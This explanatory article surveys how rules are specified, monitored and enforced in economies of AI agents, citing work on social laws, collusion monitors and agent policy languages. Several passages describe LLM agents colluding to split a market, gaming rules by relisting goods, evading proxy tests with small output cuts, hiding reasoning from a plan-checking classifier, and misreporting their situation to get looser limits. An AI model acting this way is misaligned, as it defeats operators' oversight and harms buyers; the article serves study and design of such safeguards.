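# Specifying, enforcing and adapting rules in economies of AI agents

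## What is a rule in an economy of AI agents, and how can rules differ?

An economy of AI agents is a market, or a set of linked markets, in which programs buy, sell, bid and set prices for the people and firms that deploy them. Recent interest centres on LLM agents, in which a large language model chooses actions toward a goal, often with tools (a browser, a payment account) and a memory of earlier steps. Hadfield and Koh (2025) survey the field for economists in *An Economy of AI Agents*. They describe agents that compare and buy goods for consumers, set prices, and bargain, possibly with other agents.

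Suppose a few hundred shops sell heaters on an online marketplace. Each shop has an agent that tracks its inventory and rival offers and adjusts its prices. Households use their own agents to find a heater that suits their home and budget. One company runs the site, keeps the listings, handles payment, and can remove a listing or close an account. The marketplace, together with its rules and records, is the environment, and the company is the operator. An environment can also be an auction or a shared resource such as a pool of computing time. The operator is whoever runs the environment and can apply its rules.

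A shop's agent works for the shop's profit, not for the good order of the site. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, call a population of agents a society only if its members pursue their own goals in this way. Three agents that plan, write and review one piece of code are not a society, because they share a single goal. Hadfield and Koh add that an agent may also optimize for something its own user never meant, because instructions, like contracts, cannot cover every case. The operator therefore writes rules for agents whose goals differ from its own and may differ from their users' too.

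### What a rule does

A rule can permit or forbid an action, for example by barring agents from raising a price by more than 5% in an hour. It can also set payoffs, through a listing fee, a tax on sales or a fine for late delivery. And it can define who holds a position or a right, such as which accounts count as sellers, who may read the sales records and who decides a dispute. In *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006) borrow a very similar division from the sociologist Therborn. In his terms, regulative norms describe the contributions members owe, distributive norms allocate rewards, costs and risks, and constitutive norms define the system of action and who belongs to it.

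These functions depend on one another. A fine needs an account to charge, and a price limit does little to constrain a seller whose agent can register again under a new name. Hadfield and Koh find that this layer of identification is missing for AI agents. Markets rely on property, contract and agency law, which all assume that a court can identify the parties. One remedy would tie every agent to a registered person or firm that is responsible for its actions, although liability law seldom covers conduct that nobody could foresee or control. Another would give agents legal personhood, with assets that a court could seize. It is also unclear how long a broken contract should stay on an agent's record. Permanent blacklisting deters bad behaviour, but it may also punish an agent forever for an accident.

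Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) define permissions and prohibitions exactly in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*. A constraint is a pair (*a*, φ), where *a* is an action and φ is a statement about the state of the world, and an agent may not take *a* in any state where φ is true. A social law is a set of these pairs, with at most one for each action. In the heater market, *a* could be "raise the price to *p*" and φ could be "*p* is more than 1.05 times the price an hour ago". φ could also mention how much stock is left, which would make it a different kind of rule.

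### Scope and change over time

Rules can differ in scope and in whether they change over time, two distinctions that people often confuse. A global rule has the same content for every agent and situation, while the content of a contextual rule depends on stated facts, such as the state of the market or the agent's role. A fixed rule keeps the same text or formula while agents act under it. With an adaptive rule, a person or program revises the text, the formula or its settings in response to what happens. Both global and contextual rules can be fixed or adaptive. For example, a limit on price changes could take any of these four forms.

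| | Fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| **Global** | Every seller's agent may change a price by at most 5% an hour. | One limit applies to every seller's agent, and the operator revises it each week. |
| **Contextual** | The limit is 5% an hour normally and 1% in a shortage. | Normal trading and shortages have separate limits, and the operator revises each of them. |

Small differences in the hourly limit compound into large differences in price. An agent that raises the price of a $100 heater by the full 5% every hour brings it to about $323 within a day, compared with $127 at 1%.

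Much of the confusion about whether a rule is fixed or adaptive comes from looking at the values it produces instead of the rule itself. Under the flat 5% limit, the highest price a shop may ask at noon depends on its price at eleven, so the ceiling differs between shops and changes throughout the day, but the formula stays the same. A rule that lowers the limit from 5% to 1% when a shortage begins is also fixed, because its text covers both cases from the start. Even a limit that software recalculates every Monday from last week's sales is fixed if the formula and its settings stay the same. It becomes adaptive when the operator changes how the calculation works. An adaptive rule need not be tailored to individual sellers, since a limit that the operator revises weekly can apply equally to all of them.

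Suppose the limit over five weeks runs 5%, 5%, 1%, 1%, 5%. A fixed contextual rule would produce that series if there were a shortage in weeks three and four, and so would an adaptive global limit that the operator cut and later restored. Under the contextual rule, a seller's agent could work out next week's limit from the rule's text and a stock forecast, but under the adaptive rule it would have to wait for the operator's notice or guess.

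How much guessing remains depends on a higher-order rule, which sets who may change a rule, when, and by what procedure. For example, the heater site might let the operator change the limit only on Mondays, by at most one percentage point, and after two days' notice. Sellers would then not know next month's limit, but they could work out the range it must fall in. Boella and colleagues treat such provisions as part of what makes a system normative. In their account, agents can decide whether to follow the norms, and the system specifies how and how far agents may modify them.

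Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies*, put change in the rules into a formal model of a simulated economy. They write the institutional environment at time *t* (market mechanisms, constraints, disclosure rules) as 𝓘ₜ, and give it an update function of its own:

𝓘ₜ₊₁ = Φ(𝓘ₜ, xₜ₊₁, {bₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁, zₜ₊₁})

Here x stands for aggregate conditions such as prices and output, and the braces contain every agent's beliefs, actions and private circumstances. Fixed rules are the special case in which Φ returns 𝓘ₜ unchanged. The notation is useful for simulation, but it doesn't specify who is entitled to change the rules, only how they change. Han and colleagues surveyed existing systems and found few in which institutions change from within.

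### Where the subject comes from

The formal study of such rules began with robots. Shoham and Tennenholtz, building on earlier work by Moses and Tennenholtz, had in mind a Stanford building with about a hundred mobile robots. Different members of the department would program the robots, and no one person could program them all. If the robots had to negotiate at every encounter, they might do little else. If every programmer adopts the convention that robots keep to the right of the path, the robots avoid head-on collisions without a controller or negotiation.

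Such laws can differ in how strict they are. On a grid of *n* by *n* cells, the simplest law in the paper sends every robot round a single snaking circuit of all the cells. The robots never collide and need no sensors, but a trip to a nearby cell can take on the order of *n*² steps. A looser law sets up one-way lanes with first-come priority at junctions, and requires robots that can sense their neighbours. With few robots on a large grid, a journey that would take a lone robot *t* steps takes roughly *t* + 2*n* at worst under this law. Shoham and Tennenholtz state the general trade-off: a more restrictive law lets a planner rely more on the effects of its actions, but leaves it fewer actions to plan with. They also prove that finding a useful law is NP-complete in general, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. They thought this tolerable because the designer computes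 the law only once, before the robots start work.

That design assumed a fixed law that everyone obeys. The paper ends with the questions of what happens if some agents disobey and what to do if the population of agents changes over time.

Researchers questioned almost immediately whether agents would obey the rules. *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* (1996) describes a warehouse where robots follow traffic laws and return every tool to its place, until a new designer brings in an agent that maximizes its own performance regardless of these rules. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, from the same year, notes more generally that an agent might do better by breaking a law that all the others obey. Tennenholtz (1998) acknowledged that some laws may be irrational to follow once each agent has a different designer. *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism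 for Synthesizing Social Laws* (2026) still lists unconditional obedience as the field's basic assumption and relaxing it as an urgent problem.

A second line of work, on electronic institutions, started from human markets, with the Spanish fish auction as its standard example. *Communicating Open Systems* (d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues) divides the market into "scenes" in which sellers deliver fish, buyers register, the auction runs, and the parties settle payment. Each scene has a protocol for roles rather than named agents, so a newcomer with unfamiliar software can take part by adopting a role. *An Integrated Development Environment for Electronic Institutions* (Arcos, Esteva and colleagues, 2005) defines such institutions as fixing what agents may and may not do, and under what circumstances. Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (2004) built AMELI, a software layer that mediates the agents'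 interactions and enforces the institution's rules as it does so. AMELI is an early example of an operator implemented in code, and software in that position can practise regimentation, which means making forbidden actions impossible.

Research on normative multi-agent systems started from the assumption that agents can violate rules. Boella and colleagues call norms soft constraints because agents can break them. The system therefore has to monitor behaviour and respond to violations, for instance with sanctions, which are penalties for detected violations.

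Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, point out that older agents ran on beliefs, goals and plans written by a programmer, whereas an LLM agent's behaviour comes from training that nobody can easily inspect. They note that a fact placed in the prompt holds for the session but does not change the model. The same is presumably true of a rule, which makes it harder to rely on the Stanford assumption that each programmer simply builds the law in. They also warn that people rushing to build LLM agents may rediscover problems that the earlier literature had already worked through.

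*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) defines a "sandbox economy" as a set of linked digital markets where AI agents transact with one another, and classifies such economies along two dimensions. The first is whether the economy is intentional, meaning somebody designed it, or emergent, meaning it grew out of widespread adoption of AI agents. The second is permeability, which is how much events inside the economy can affect the human economy and vice versa. The paper argues that the present course leads to an emergent and highly permeable economy. At that extreme, agents would be taking part in the existing economy rather than a separate one.

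They worry about contagion, and cite the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading helped cause a sudden market collapse. Hadfield and Koh put the loss at about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Separate currencies for agents and controls at the points of exchange might slow such a spread, but sealing the agents' economy off completely would make it useless, since the agents exist to get things done for people outside it. Permeability is also a collective property that no single actor controls, which limits what one site's rules can do. The heater site can cap price changes in its own listings, but the cap does nothing about a panic on a neighbouring site, or about shops that move their stock there. Tomašev and colleagues offer a framework and design ideas but don't test them, and Lee and colleagues maintain that no population of AI agents yet meets their conditions for a society.

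### Predictability and compliance

Rules differ in predictability, which is how well an agent can foresee which rule will apply to its action and with what consequence. One way to measure it is to ask the sellers' agents, before each week starts, for the probability that the limit will be 1%, then compare their answers with the limit the operator applied. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast error, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the limit was 1%, 0 if not), so lower is better. An agent that answered 0.8 scores 0.04 if the limit turns out to be 1% and 0.64 if it does not.

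Such a score means little without a time horizon. If the operator revises a limit weekly, sellers may be able to predict it perfectly an hour ahead but no better than chance a month ahead. The operator can lengthen the horizon by promising not to change the limit before a given date, if the sellers believe the promise (economists call a credible promise like this commitment). Sellers have to forecast the consequence of a breach separately, since a seller who knows the limit exactly may still not know whether a breach will be penalized. Shoham and Tennenholtz were concerned with a somewhat different kind of predictability. Their stricter laws narrow the range of things that can happen to an agent after it acts, which makes outcomes under a rule easier to predict, but not the rule itself.

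Compliance means acting as the rule requires, whatever the reason. The obvious measure is the share of actions that stay within the rule, but it can make the rule look more effective than it is, because it includes actions that would have stayed within the rule anyway. For example, if the heater site logs 10,000 price changes in a week and 100 of them break the limit, the compliance rate is 99%. But if the agents would have exceeded the limit only 500 times without the rule, they still broke it in a fifth of the cases where it could have made a difference. To estimate the 500, the operator needs a comparison, such as trading before the limit was introduced.

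Whether a rule works also depends on who complies. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge ask which agents must comply for a system of norms to succeed, and what proportion of the population is enough (in the seminar volume *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Boella, Noriega and colleagues, 2009). On a narrow path, a single robot on the wrong side can cause a crash. In the heater market, a few small shops could ignore the limit with little effect, but one large seller with half the stock could make it ineffective.

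Either count can miss gaming, which means satisfying a rule's wording or measurement while defeating its purpose. If a shop's agent deletes a $100 listing and opens a new one for the same heater at $140, the log may show no price change. The operator would have to track what buyers pay for that heater model across listings to see the 40% rise.

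## How can a rule be written so that AI agents and software can apply it?

A limit on price changes is easy to write exactly, because the old and new prices are both numbers in the operator's records. Many rules have no such numbers to refer to, including the rule that competing firms must choose their quantities independently. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) writes this rule in several forms for a simulated market.

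In that market, two firms, each run by an LLM agent, make the same two products. Every round, both firms simultaneously decide how much of each product to make, and a product's price falls as their combined output of it rises (a Cournot market). The agents cannot message each other, but they see past prices, total output and their own market share. The experiment replicates one from 2024 by Lin and colleagues, in which the agents tended to divide the market, each making mostly the product that cost it less. A firm that is the only maker of a product can raise its price by producing less, and the rule is meant to prevent this.

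### One rule in four forms

The simplest way to write a rule is as a sentence in each agent's prompt. The researchers' version bans coordinating output, leaving products to a rival and holding back production to raise prices. Anyone can read it, and it covers a lot, including kinds of signalling that nobody has thought to measure. But it is imprecise. A firm with lower costs for one product should make more of that product, and the rule doesn't define when this becomes market division. The operator also can't tell from the sentence whether an agent applied it, and in the trials it did not reliably change what the firms did.

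A structured norm splits the sentence into fields. One widely used scheme is the institutional grammar that Crawford and Ostrom published in 1995. Its acronym, ADICO, stands for attribute, deontic, aim, condition and "or else", and a later version, ABDICO, adds the object. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues fill in the fields roughly like this:

| Element | Meaning | In this rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | Who has to follow the rule | Any firm in the market |
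| Deontic | Obligation, permission or prohibition | Obligation |
| Aim | The action or outcome at issue | Choose quantities independently |
| Object | What the aim applies to | The firm's quantity decision for each product |
| Condition | What triggers the rule | A monitoring program finds evidence of collusion in public market data |
| Or else | What follows a violation | The firm's status changes from "active" to "warning" |

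A program can now look up whom the rule binds and which penalty follows, and a reviewer can spot a missing field. But "independently" is no clearer than it was in the prompt. Read literally, the condition also obliges a firm to choose independently only after the monitor has found evidence against it. Presumably the duty is meant to hold always, and the evidence is meant to trigger only the warning.

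NPL(s), a programming language for norms, keeps the duty and the penalty apart. Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, give each norm an activation condition. When the condition becomes true, the program creates an obligation that names the agent, the circumstances in which the duty stays in force, the state the agent must bring about, and a deadline. Separate sanction rules cover what happens if the agent misses the deadline, and they can have conditions of their own, such as sparing an agent in an emergency. The firms' rule might look like this:

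```
norm n1: round_open(T)
  -> obligation(firm1, in_market(firm1), independent_quantities(T), round_end(T))
  if unfulfilled: warn(firm1) .
```

Someone still has to define `independent_quantities`, and this is where the rule becomes hard. Independence is a fact about how a firm reached its decision, and the market records only the decision. Executable code therefore has to test a proxy. The monitor in *Institutional AI* uses four:

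- whether the firms change output in the same direction, by more than a set percentage, in one round;
- whether their quantities stay unusually similar for several rounds;
- how far one firm dominates each product, using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (the sum of the squared market shares, which for two firms runs from 0.5 for an even split to 1 for a monopoly);
- how unevenly each firm spreads its output across the two products.

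None of these tests calls a language model, so the same data always give the same result and anyone can rerun them. But they can miss collusion. In the market that Lin and colleagues used, a unit costs each firm $40 for its cheaper product and $50 for the other, and the price is 100 − *Q*/2, where *Q* is combined output. If each firm simply maximizes its own profit given the other's output, it makes about 46.7 units of its cheaper product and 26.7 of the other. The index is then 0.54 and the price $63.33. If both firms then cut their output of both products by 10%, the price rises to $67 and each firm's profit rises by about 7%, but every market share stays the same, so the tests for dominance and specialization detect nothing. The firms could avoid the first test by cutting in small steps.

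The tests can also err in the other direction. Lin and colleagues' agents often settled near 80 units of one product and 5 of the other, which counts as severe collusion on the specialization scale in *Institutional AI*. But 85 units sell for only $57.50 each, less than when the firms choose independently. The code is precise, but it covers only the patterns its writers thought of, and a reader needs some economics to see what it tests. None of the four tests compares total output with the competitive level, so the code omits part of the prompt's ban.

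The last form changes payoffs. When the monitor finds evidence, the operator can fine a firm 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a sufficient condition for deterrence:

*pS* ≥ Δπ

Here Δπ is the extra profit per round from colluding, *p* is the probability that evidence leads to a penalty, and *S* is the expected loss when it does. If the two firms split the market completely and each made the monopoly quantity, each would earn $1,800 a round instead of about $1,444, so Δπ is about $356. A single 35% fine would cost $630, so *p* would have to be at least 56% to remove the gain.

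A fine works even if the agent doesn't understand or accept the rule, and the operator can check the arithmetic. But the fine depends on the same proxy, so the firms still pay no fine for the 10% cut in output. An agent also learns little from a fine about what the operator wants, and may treat it as a price worth paying. The researchers acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds. Their system combines the forms: a structured norm states the duty, code tests for violations, fines change the payoffs, and a notice in the prompt tells each firm its current status.

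### Languages for checking an agent's actions

Policy languages give operators a standard way to write rules that software checks while an agent is running. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, build each rule from a trigger, one or more predicates (tests that come out true or false) and a response. One of their examples concerns an agent that can send money. The trigger is a transfer, the predicate is true if the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user. The software evaluates the rule after the agent has chosen the action but before it takes effect. It can also stop the task, carry out a preset action or make the model reconsider. A rule for the firms could have the same shape:

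```
rule @inspect_specialization
trigger submit_quantities
check makes_only_one_product
enforce user_inspection
end
```

This is easy to read, but what the rule does depends mostly on the predicate, a function written elsewhere. A predicate named `is_destructive_cmd` might only search a program for the command `rm` and so miss a script that deletes files some other way. Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules from descriptions and examples. For a robot doing household tasks, about 96% of what those rules flagged was hazardous, but they missed 29% of the hazards. Anyone reviewing such rules would have to look for what they leave out as well as check what they contain.

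AgentSpec rules mostly concern one action at a time, while Sapien, a policy engine built mainly at Google, covers whole sequences of tool calls. In the system that Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Sapien*, an LLM writes a new policy for each task from the user's request and the tools' documentation. It does this before the agent reads any emails or web pages, which might contain planted instructions. The policy is an extended regular expression, a notation that programmers normally use to match patterns in text. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", it might be:

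```
list_invoices@inv . pay(vendor="Acme", amount=PREDICATE(on_invoice))
```

The dot means "then", `@inv` stores the result of the first call, and the predicate compares the payment with that result. The agent therefore can't pay before it reads the invoices, pay a different company or invent an amount. Other operators allow choices, repetition and subtasks that can run in any order. If the user asks the agent to do whatever is on a to-do list, `defer` leaves part of the policy blank, and the LLM fills it in once the agent has fetched the list.

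Some conditions, such as whether an email faithfully summarizes a document, cannot be checked by a simple function. For these, Sapien has "semantic predicates", which put a yes/no question to an LLM acting as a classifier. The classifier is given only the texts it needs to compare, not everything the agent has done. Instructions hidden in those texts may still make it answer wrongly, but a wrong "yes" cannot authorize anything that the rest of the policy forbids. If the policy allows one email to Alice, a wrong "yes" can let through a bad summary, but not a second email or an email to someone else.

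A semantic predicate might measure independence better than market shares do. The firms' agents keep written plans, and a classifier could judge whether a plan relies on the rival staying out of a product. However, the agent writes those plans itself and could leave that reasoning out if it expected the check. The operator would also find a classifier's adverse judgment harder to defend to a firm than a number above a published threshold.

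More ordinary mistakes can also spoil a policy. One of Sapien's predicates required "London Luxury Hotel" when the database had "London Luxury", so it blocked a legitimate action. In another policy, the LLM got a parameter's name wrong, which left the real parameter without any limit. Tiffany and colleagues point out that checking policies against the tools' specifications would catch misnamed parameters.

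### Rules about sequences and several agents

A series of actions can break a rule even when each action is acceptable alone. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, give an example from driving software, which estimates how a dashcam is moving and uses the estimate to pick out moving objects. The rule is that an estimate must pass validation before the next step uses it. In one recorded run the agent skipped the validation, although every tool call looked correct and the final output passed its format checks. They write the rule as a formula:

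□(reqVal(*x*) ∧ consume(*x*) ⇒ ◇⁻valid(*x*))

Under this rule, an item *x* that needs validation must have passed it before any step uses *x*. To check this, software needs a record of earlier events and a way to tell when two steps involve the same item. Li and colleagues argue that AgentSpec lacks such a record. AgentSpec's formal definition does pass the agent's history to each predicate, but Wang and colleagues describe its checks on actions as using only the current state and the planned action.

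The type of rule also affects when software can find a violation. Software can block a forbidden action, or one whose precondition is missing, before the action takes effect. If a rule requires a later response, such as delivering goods after taking payment, the software has to wait until a deadline or the end of the run to tell whether the rule was broken.

Applying the firms' rule requires a record of both firms over several rounds. When a firm submits its quantities, its market share depends on what the rival submits in the same round, so software attached to one agent cannot compute it. The operator can, because it receives both submissions. But if the firms' agents had a private channel outside the market, even a complete market record would show the operator only the channel's effect on quantities. Similarly, VIGIL cannot monitor what happens inside an opaque script that the agent runs.

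### How hard is it to compute a good rule?

A designer could also use a computer to search for the rule. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) define this problem in terms of "focal" states, which agents may need to move between, such as the loading points in a warehouse. A social law is useful if an agent in any focal state has a legal plan that is guaranteed to take it to any other focal state, whatever the other law-abiding agents do. They proved that finding such a law is NP-complete. A designer can check a proposed law fairly quickly, but the number of possible laws grows exponentially. With ten actions and twenty states, and each action either allowed or forbidden in each state, there are 2²⁰⁰ possible laws, or about 10⁶⁰.

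The result assumes a simplified world in which all agents have the same possible states and actions, face the same constraints, move in step and obey the law. Shoham and Tennenholtz regard the uniformity as a convenience and say their results do not depend on it. They also expected a designer to compute the law only once, which is less realistic in an economy where firms enter and products change.

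NP-completeness describes the worst case for an automatic method, and people can often find a useful rule without searching. As Shoham and Tennenholtz note, nobody needs to simulate every driver's route to see the value of keeping to the right. They also identified special cases in which a computer can find a law efficiently. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) proves that deriving or revising a norm from records of behaviour is NP-complete too. *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* shows that the problem is at least as hard when the designer wants the most valuable law and must rely on agents to report their values truthfully.

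Designers often need to compare a few candidate rules. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000) propose minimality (forbidding no more than necessary) and simplicity as grounds for choosing among useful laws. Fernandez, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments*, compare laws by what they guarantee each agent when actions have uncertain outcomes. They calculate *E*, the amount an agent could expect to earn under the law if every other agent stuck to a default such as doing nothing. The law is α-robust if each agent still gets at least α × *E* when all of them plan as though they were alone.

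A 10 mph speed limit for self-driving cars, for example, would give a high α but a low *E*. A strict law with α = 0.95 and *E* = 60 would guarantee 0.95 × 60 = 57, while a looser law with α = 0.7 and *E* = 100 would guarantee 0.7 × 100 = 70. The method solves a set of planning problems for single agents, which is much easier than planning for all of them jointly. So far Fernandez and colleagues have tried it only on toy environments, and they still assume that everyone obeys.

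### When rules conflict or leave gaps

Rules that each make sense alone can be impossible to follow together. Suppose the operator requires each firm to make at least 40 units of its cheaper product, and also bars any firm from supplying more than 65% of a product. If a firm's only rival makes 15 units, making the required 40 gives the firm a 73% share, which breaks the second rule. The conflict is hard to see from the rules alone because it depends on how much the rival makes.

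Policy languages do not necessarily resolve such conflicts. VIGIL requires a run to satisfy every statement in the policy, so if two statements contradict each other, no run can pass. When an action activates several rules, AgentSpec applies the responses of all of them, but its definition does not specify the order. If one rule set a car's following distance to 10 metres and another set it to 20, the result could depend on which one the software applied last.

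A priority order settles in advance which rule or goal prevails when two conflict. BOID, an older agent design that Yan and colleagues review, ranks an agent's obligations against its desires and intentions. A "socially responsible" agent puts obligations first, while a "selfish" one puts desires first. The firms' prompts contain a similar conflict between an instruction to maximize long-run profit and the ban on collusion, but they don't rank the two. An operator can't inspect how a language model weighs them, but it can build a ranking into its own software, for instance by suspending the 65% limit whenever a firm needs to exceed it to meet the minimum. A fixed ranking is easy to predict, but it may allow a firm a very large market share just to secure one or two units of supply.

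When no rule covers an action, the default determines whether it is allowed. AgentSpec allows an action unless a rule matches it, and the language behind NPL(s) likewise permits whatever the norms leave out. Sapien refuses any tool call that its policy does not list, but it leaves an argument unrestricted if the policy doesn't mention it. A policy that lists `pay` and restricts only the vendor would therefore allow a payment of any amount. Under refusal by default, a task can fail when a tool breaks and the policy has no room for a workaround. Refusal by default makes more sense for payments and deletions, which are hard to reverse, than for decisions about what to produce, where a market benefits from choices that the operator did not foresee.

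## Should a rule be the same for everyone or depend on the context?

Suppose an operator manages two fisheries, one that holds at most 100 fish and one that holds at most 40. The fish left after each harvest double before the next one, up to the fishery's capacity. If *S* is the stock before a harvest, *h* the harvest and *K* the capacity, the next stock is

*S*′ = min(*K*, 2(*S* − *h*))

One AI agent fishes each fishery and takes as much as the rule allows. A full fishery can lose half its fish each round and refill before the next, so the large one can sustain a catch of 50 per round and the small one 20. The table shows the combined catch under four caps, starting with both fisheries full.

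| Cap for each fishery | Round 1 | Round 2 | Every later round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 35 | 70 | 45 | 35 |
| 50 | 90 | 50 | 50 |
| Half the capacity | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The first three caps are global rules. A cap of 20 is the highest the small fishery can sustain. Under a cap of 21, its stock falls from 40 to 38, 34, 26, 10 and then zero. A cap of 35 leaves 5 fish after one harvest and none after two.

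A cap of half of each fishery's capacity is a contextual rule, and it yields 30 more fish a round than the uniform cap of 20. If both fisheries have to survive, the operator should therefore give up at most 30 fish a round to find out which fishery an agent is in. If only the total catch matters, the best uniform cap is 50, which wipes out the small fishery at once but yields 50 fish a round from the large one. The contextual rule then yields only 20 more fish a round than the uniform cap.

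The value of context also depends on how much the situations differ. When both fisheries must survive, the gain is half the difference between their capacities. If the second fishery held 90 fish instead of 40, a uniform cap of 45 would yield 90 fish a round and the contextual cap would yield 95, so checking would be worth at most 5 fish.

### When agents misreport their situation

The operator may have to ask the agents where they are fishing. If an agent in the small fishery claims to be in the large one, its cap rises to 50 and it can take all 40 fish. An agent that plans to stay would be foolish to lie, since it gains 20 fish once and loses 20 in every later round. But an agent that is about to leave, or whose owner judges it on this week's catch, may find the lie worthwhile. The catches are then the same as under a uniform cap of 50, and more generally, a contextual rule becomes a global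 rule with the most generous terms if anyone can claim those terms and nobody checks.

Checking the context that a rule depends on costs less per round if the result stays accurate for longer. A fishery's capacity hardly changes, so a survey that costs 300 fish and stays accurate for 30 rounds costs only 10 fish a round. A rule that depends on the day's weather or shortages needs a new check each time it is applied.

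Checks can also go wrong. If the operator mistakes the large fishery for the small one, it loses 30 fish that round, but the opposite mistake destroys the small fishery for good. With a 1% chance of that second mistake each round, the small fishery would last 100 rounds on average. The operator should therefore apply the lower cap when in doubt.

Sometimes a price can replace the check. Suppose every agent may either fish under the cap of 20 or pay 25 fish a round for a licence to take 50. The agent in the large fishery can land 30 more fish with a licence, so it buys one. The agent in the small fishery could land only 20 more, so it doesn't, even if it plans to leave. Any fee between 20 and 30 fish separates the two agents without anyone having to question them. This works only because the licence is worth more to the agent that is meant to have it. If the small fishery held 60 fish and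 the basic cap were 30, either agent could land 20 more with a licence, and no fee would separate them.

### The cost of deciding in advance

Someone also has to write the rule, and everyone has to work out what it means for them. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, analyses these burdens in law. He uses "rule" more narrowly than it is used elsewhere in this subject, to mean a command whose content lawmakers settle before people act, while a judge or official settles the content of a "standard" afterwards. A 55 mph speed limit is a rule, and a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard.

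Rules usually cost more to create, because someone has to investigate in advance which speeds are dangerous. Standards cost more to use, because each driver has to estimate what a court would call unreasonable, and the court has to decide each case afresh. Drafting is paid for once but the costs of use recur, so rules suit conduct that happens often. If a rule costs $20,000 more to draft than a standard but saves $2 each time someone applies it, it pays for itself after 10,000 decisions. An online marketplace might have that many price changes in a week, but a type of dispute that comes up ten times a year would take 1,000 years to reach that number.

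Kaplow adds that people are more likely to act as the law intends when they can cheaply find out what it requires. An agent that has to pay a lawyer to interpret a standard may guess instead.

He also distinguishes when a decision is made from how detailed it is. The half-capacity cap depends on context, but an agent can work it out before it fishes. "Take no more than the fishery can bear" is worded the same for everyone, but nobody knows exactly what it permits until someone rules on it. A contextual rule can therefore be more predictable than a global one.

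AI makes both standards and detailed rules cheaper to apply. A program can look up its limit in a schedule of a thousand lines at almost no cost, and a language model can judge thousands of cases under a standard for much less than a court would charge. It isn't obvious whether rules or standards benefit more.

Lawmakers can word a rule categorically without settling in advance what it requires. The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires large platforms to let app developers tell customers about offers elsewhere "free of charge". Marar (2026), in *Brightline Rules and Case-by-Case Courts*, describes how Apple tried to comply by allowing links to outside websites but charging a 17% fee on the resulting sales. The European Commission accepted that Apple could charge for its part in such sales, but considered 17% too much. Apple replaced the fee with two charges of 5% and 10%, and the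 Commission fined it €500 million in April 2025. According to Marar, Apple still had no clear answer in early 2026 about which fees were legal.

In the United States, Epic Games challenged similar restrictions under a California law that has courts weigh a practice's harms against its benefits. Marar, who opposes bringing EU-style rules to America, argues that this approach gave Apple and developers clearer guidance. The evidence for that is mixed. Epic sued in 2020, and in December 2025 an appeals court held that Apple could charge a reasonable fee and sent the case back to a lower court to decide the amount. Developers need to know the fee to set their prices, and neither the EU rule nor the California standard had yet settled it.

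### Specific commands written by machines

Casey and Niblett (2017), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, argue that technology could make this choice unnecessary. Lawmakers would set a goal, and machines would translate it into a vast catalogue of simple commands, called micro-directives, covering every possible situation. An operator that wanted to keep both fisheries productive could tell one boat "50 fish today" and the other "20 fish today". The goal can be as broad as a standard, while the agent gets an instruction as clear as a rule. AI agents seem especially suited to this because a program can request its current limit just before it acts.

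One objection to context-dependent rules is that they can be hard to explain. Schneier on Security's *AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement* (2023) describes hypothetical directives from a system so complex that nobody can explain its reasoning, although ignoring one would still count as evidence in a prosecution. Speed cameras already put the burden of proof on the car's owner. In an online market, a seller limited to a 1% price rise while a rival is allowed 5% would want to know why. The cause could be a difference in stock, a software error or favouritism, and the seller could hardly contest the limit without knowing which.

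Another objection concerns equal treatment. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) argues that rules which AI agents adapt in real time would not be general and public, as people expect law to be, and would amount to arbitrary power. He also warns that machines could make new rules faster than people can learn them, or make rules that people cannot follow.

These objections are weaker against a formula that everyone can read. Under the half-capacity cap, the two boats get different limits, but each owner can recalculate both and see that they come from the same formula. An owner can't do that if the limits come from a learned model with thousands of inputs. A program may be able to process such directives, but the person or firm that has to pay the fine still has reason to want an explanation.

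Publishing the formula does less to make up for the loss of public argument. When a court decides what is reasonable, both sides make their case and the judge gives reasons that others can criticize. With micro-directives, much of that choice is hidden in the goal and data that somebody gave the machine. Kolt worries that if AI agents also enforced the law perfectly, they could penalize people before anyone had time to challenge the law in court. He also points out a conflict of interest, because an AI agent that helps write or enforce the rules for AI agents could make those rules more lenient. But he acknowledges that machine-made laws might be more consistent than human ones. An operator could keep some room for argument by recording the facts behind each directive and hearing appeals before imposing a penalty.

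Specific directives also create more opportunities to misreport. If a boat's limit depends on its location, crew, fuel and past catches, its owner can misstate four facts instead of one.

### Gaps in the text

Writing a command for every situation would require a person or program to foresee every situation. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that this is as unrealistic for AI systems as it is for contracts. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what the parties should do in every circumstance. Contracts are incomplete because the parties can't foresee everything, describing what they do foresee takes effort, and a court may be unable to verify the facts that matter.

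The goals people give AI systems have similar gaps. Suppose a designer rewards a robot for carrying boxes across a room, and someone puts a vase in its path. If the reward has no penalty for hitting the vase, the robot has no reason to avoid it. A human worker with the same instructions would walk around the vase, because law and custom add unwritten terms to the job. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that an AI system needs access to something that plays the same role as law and custom.

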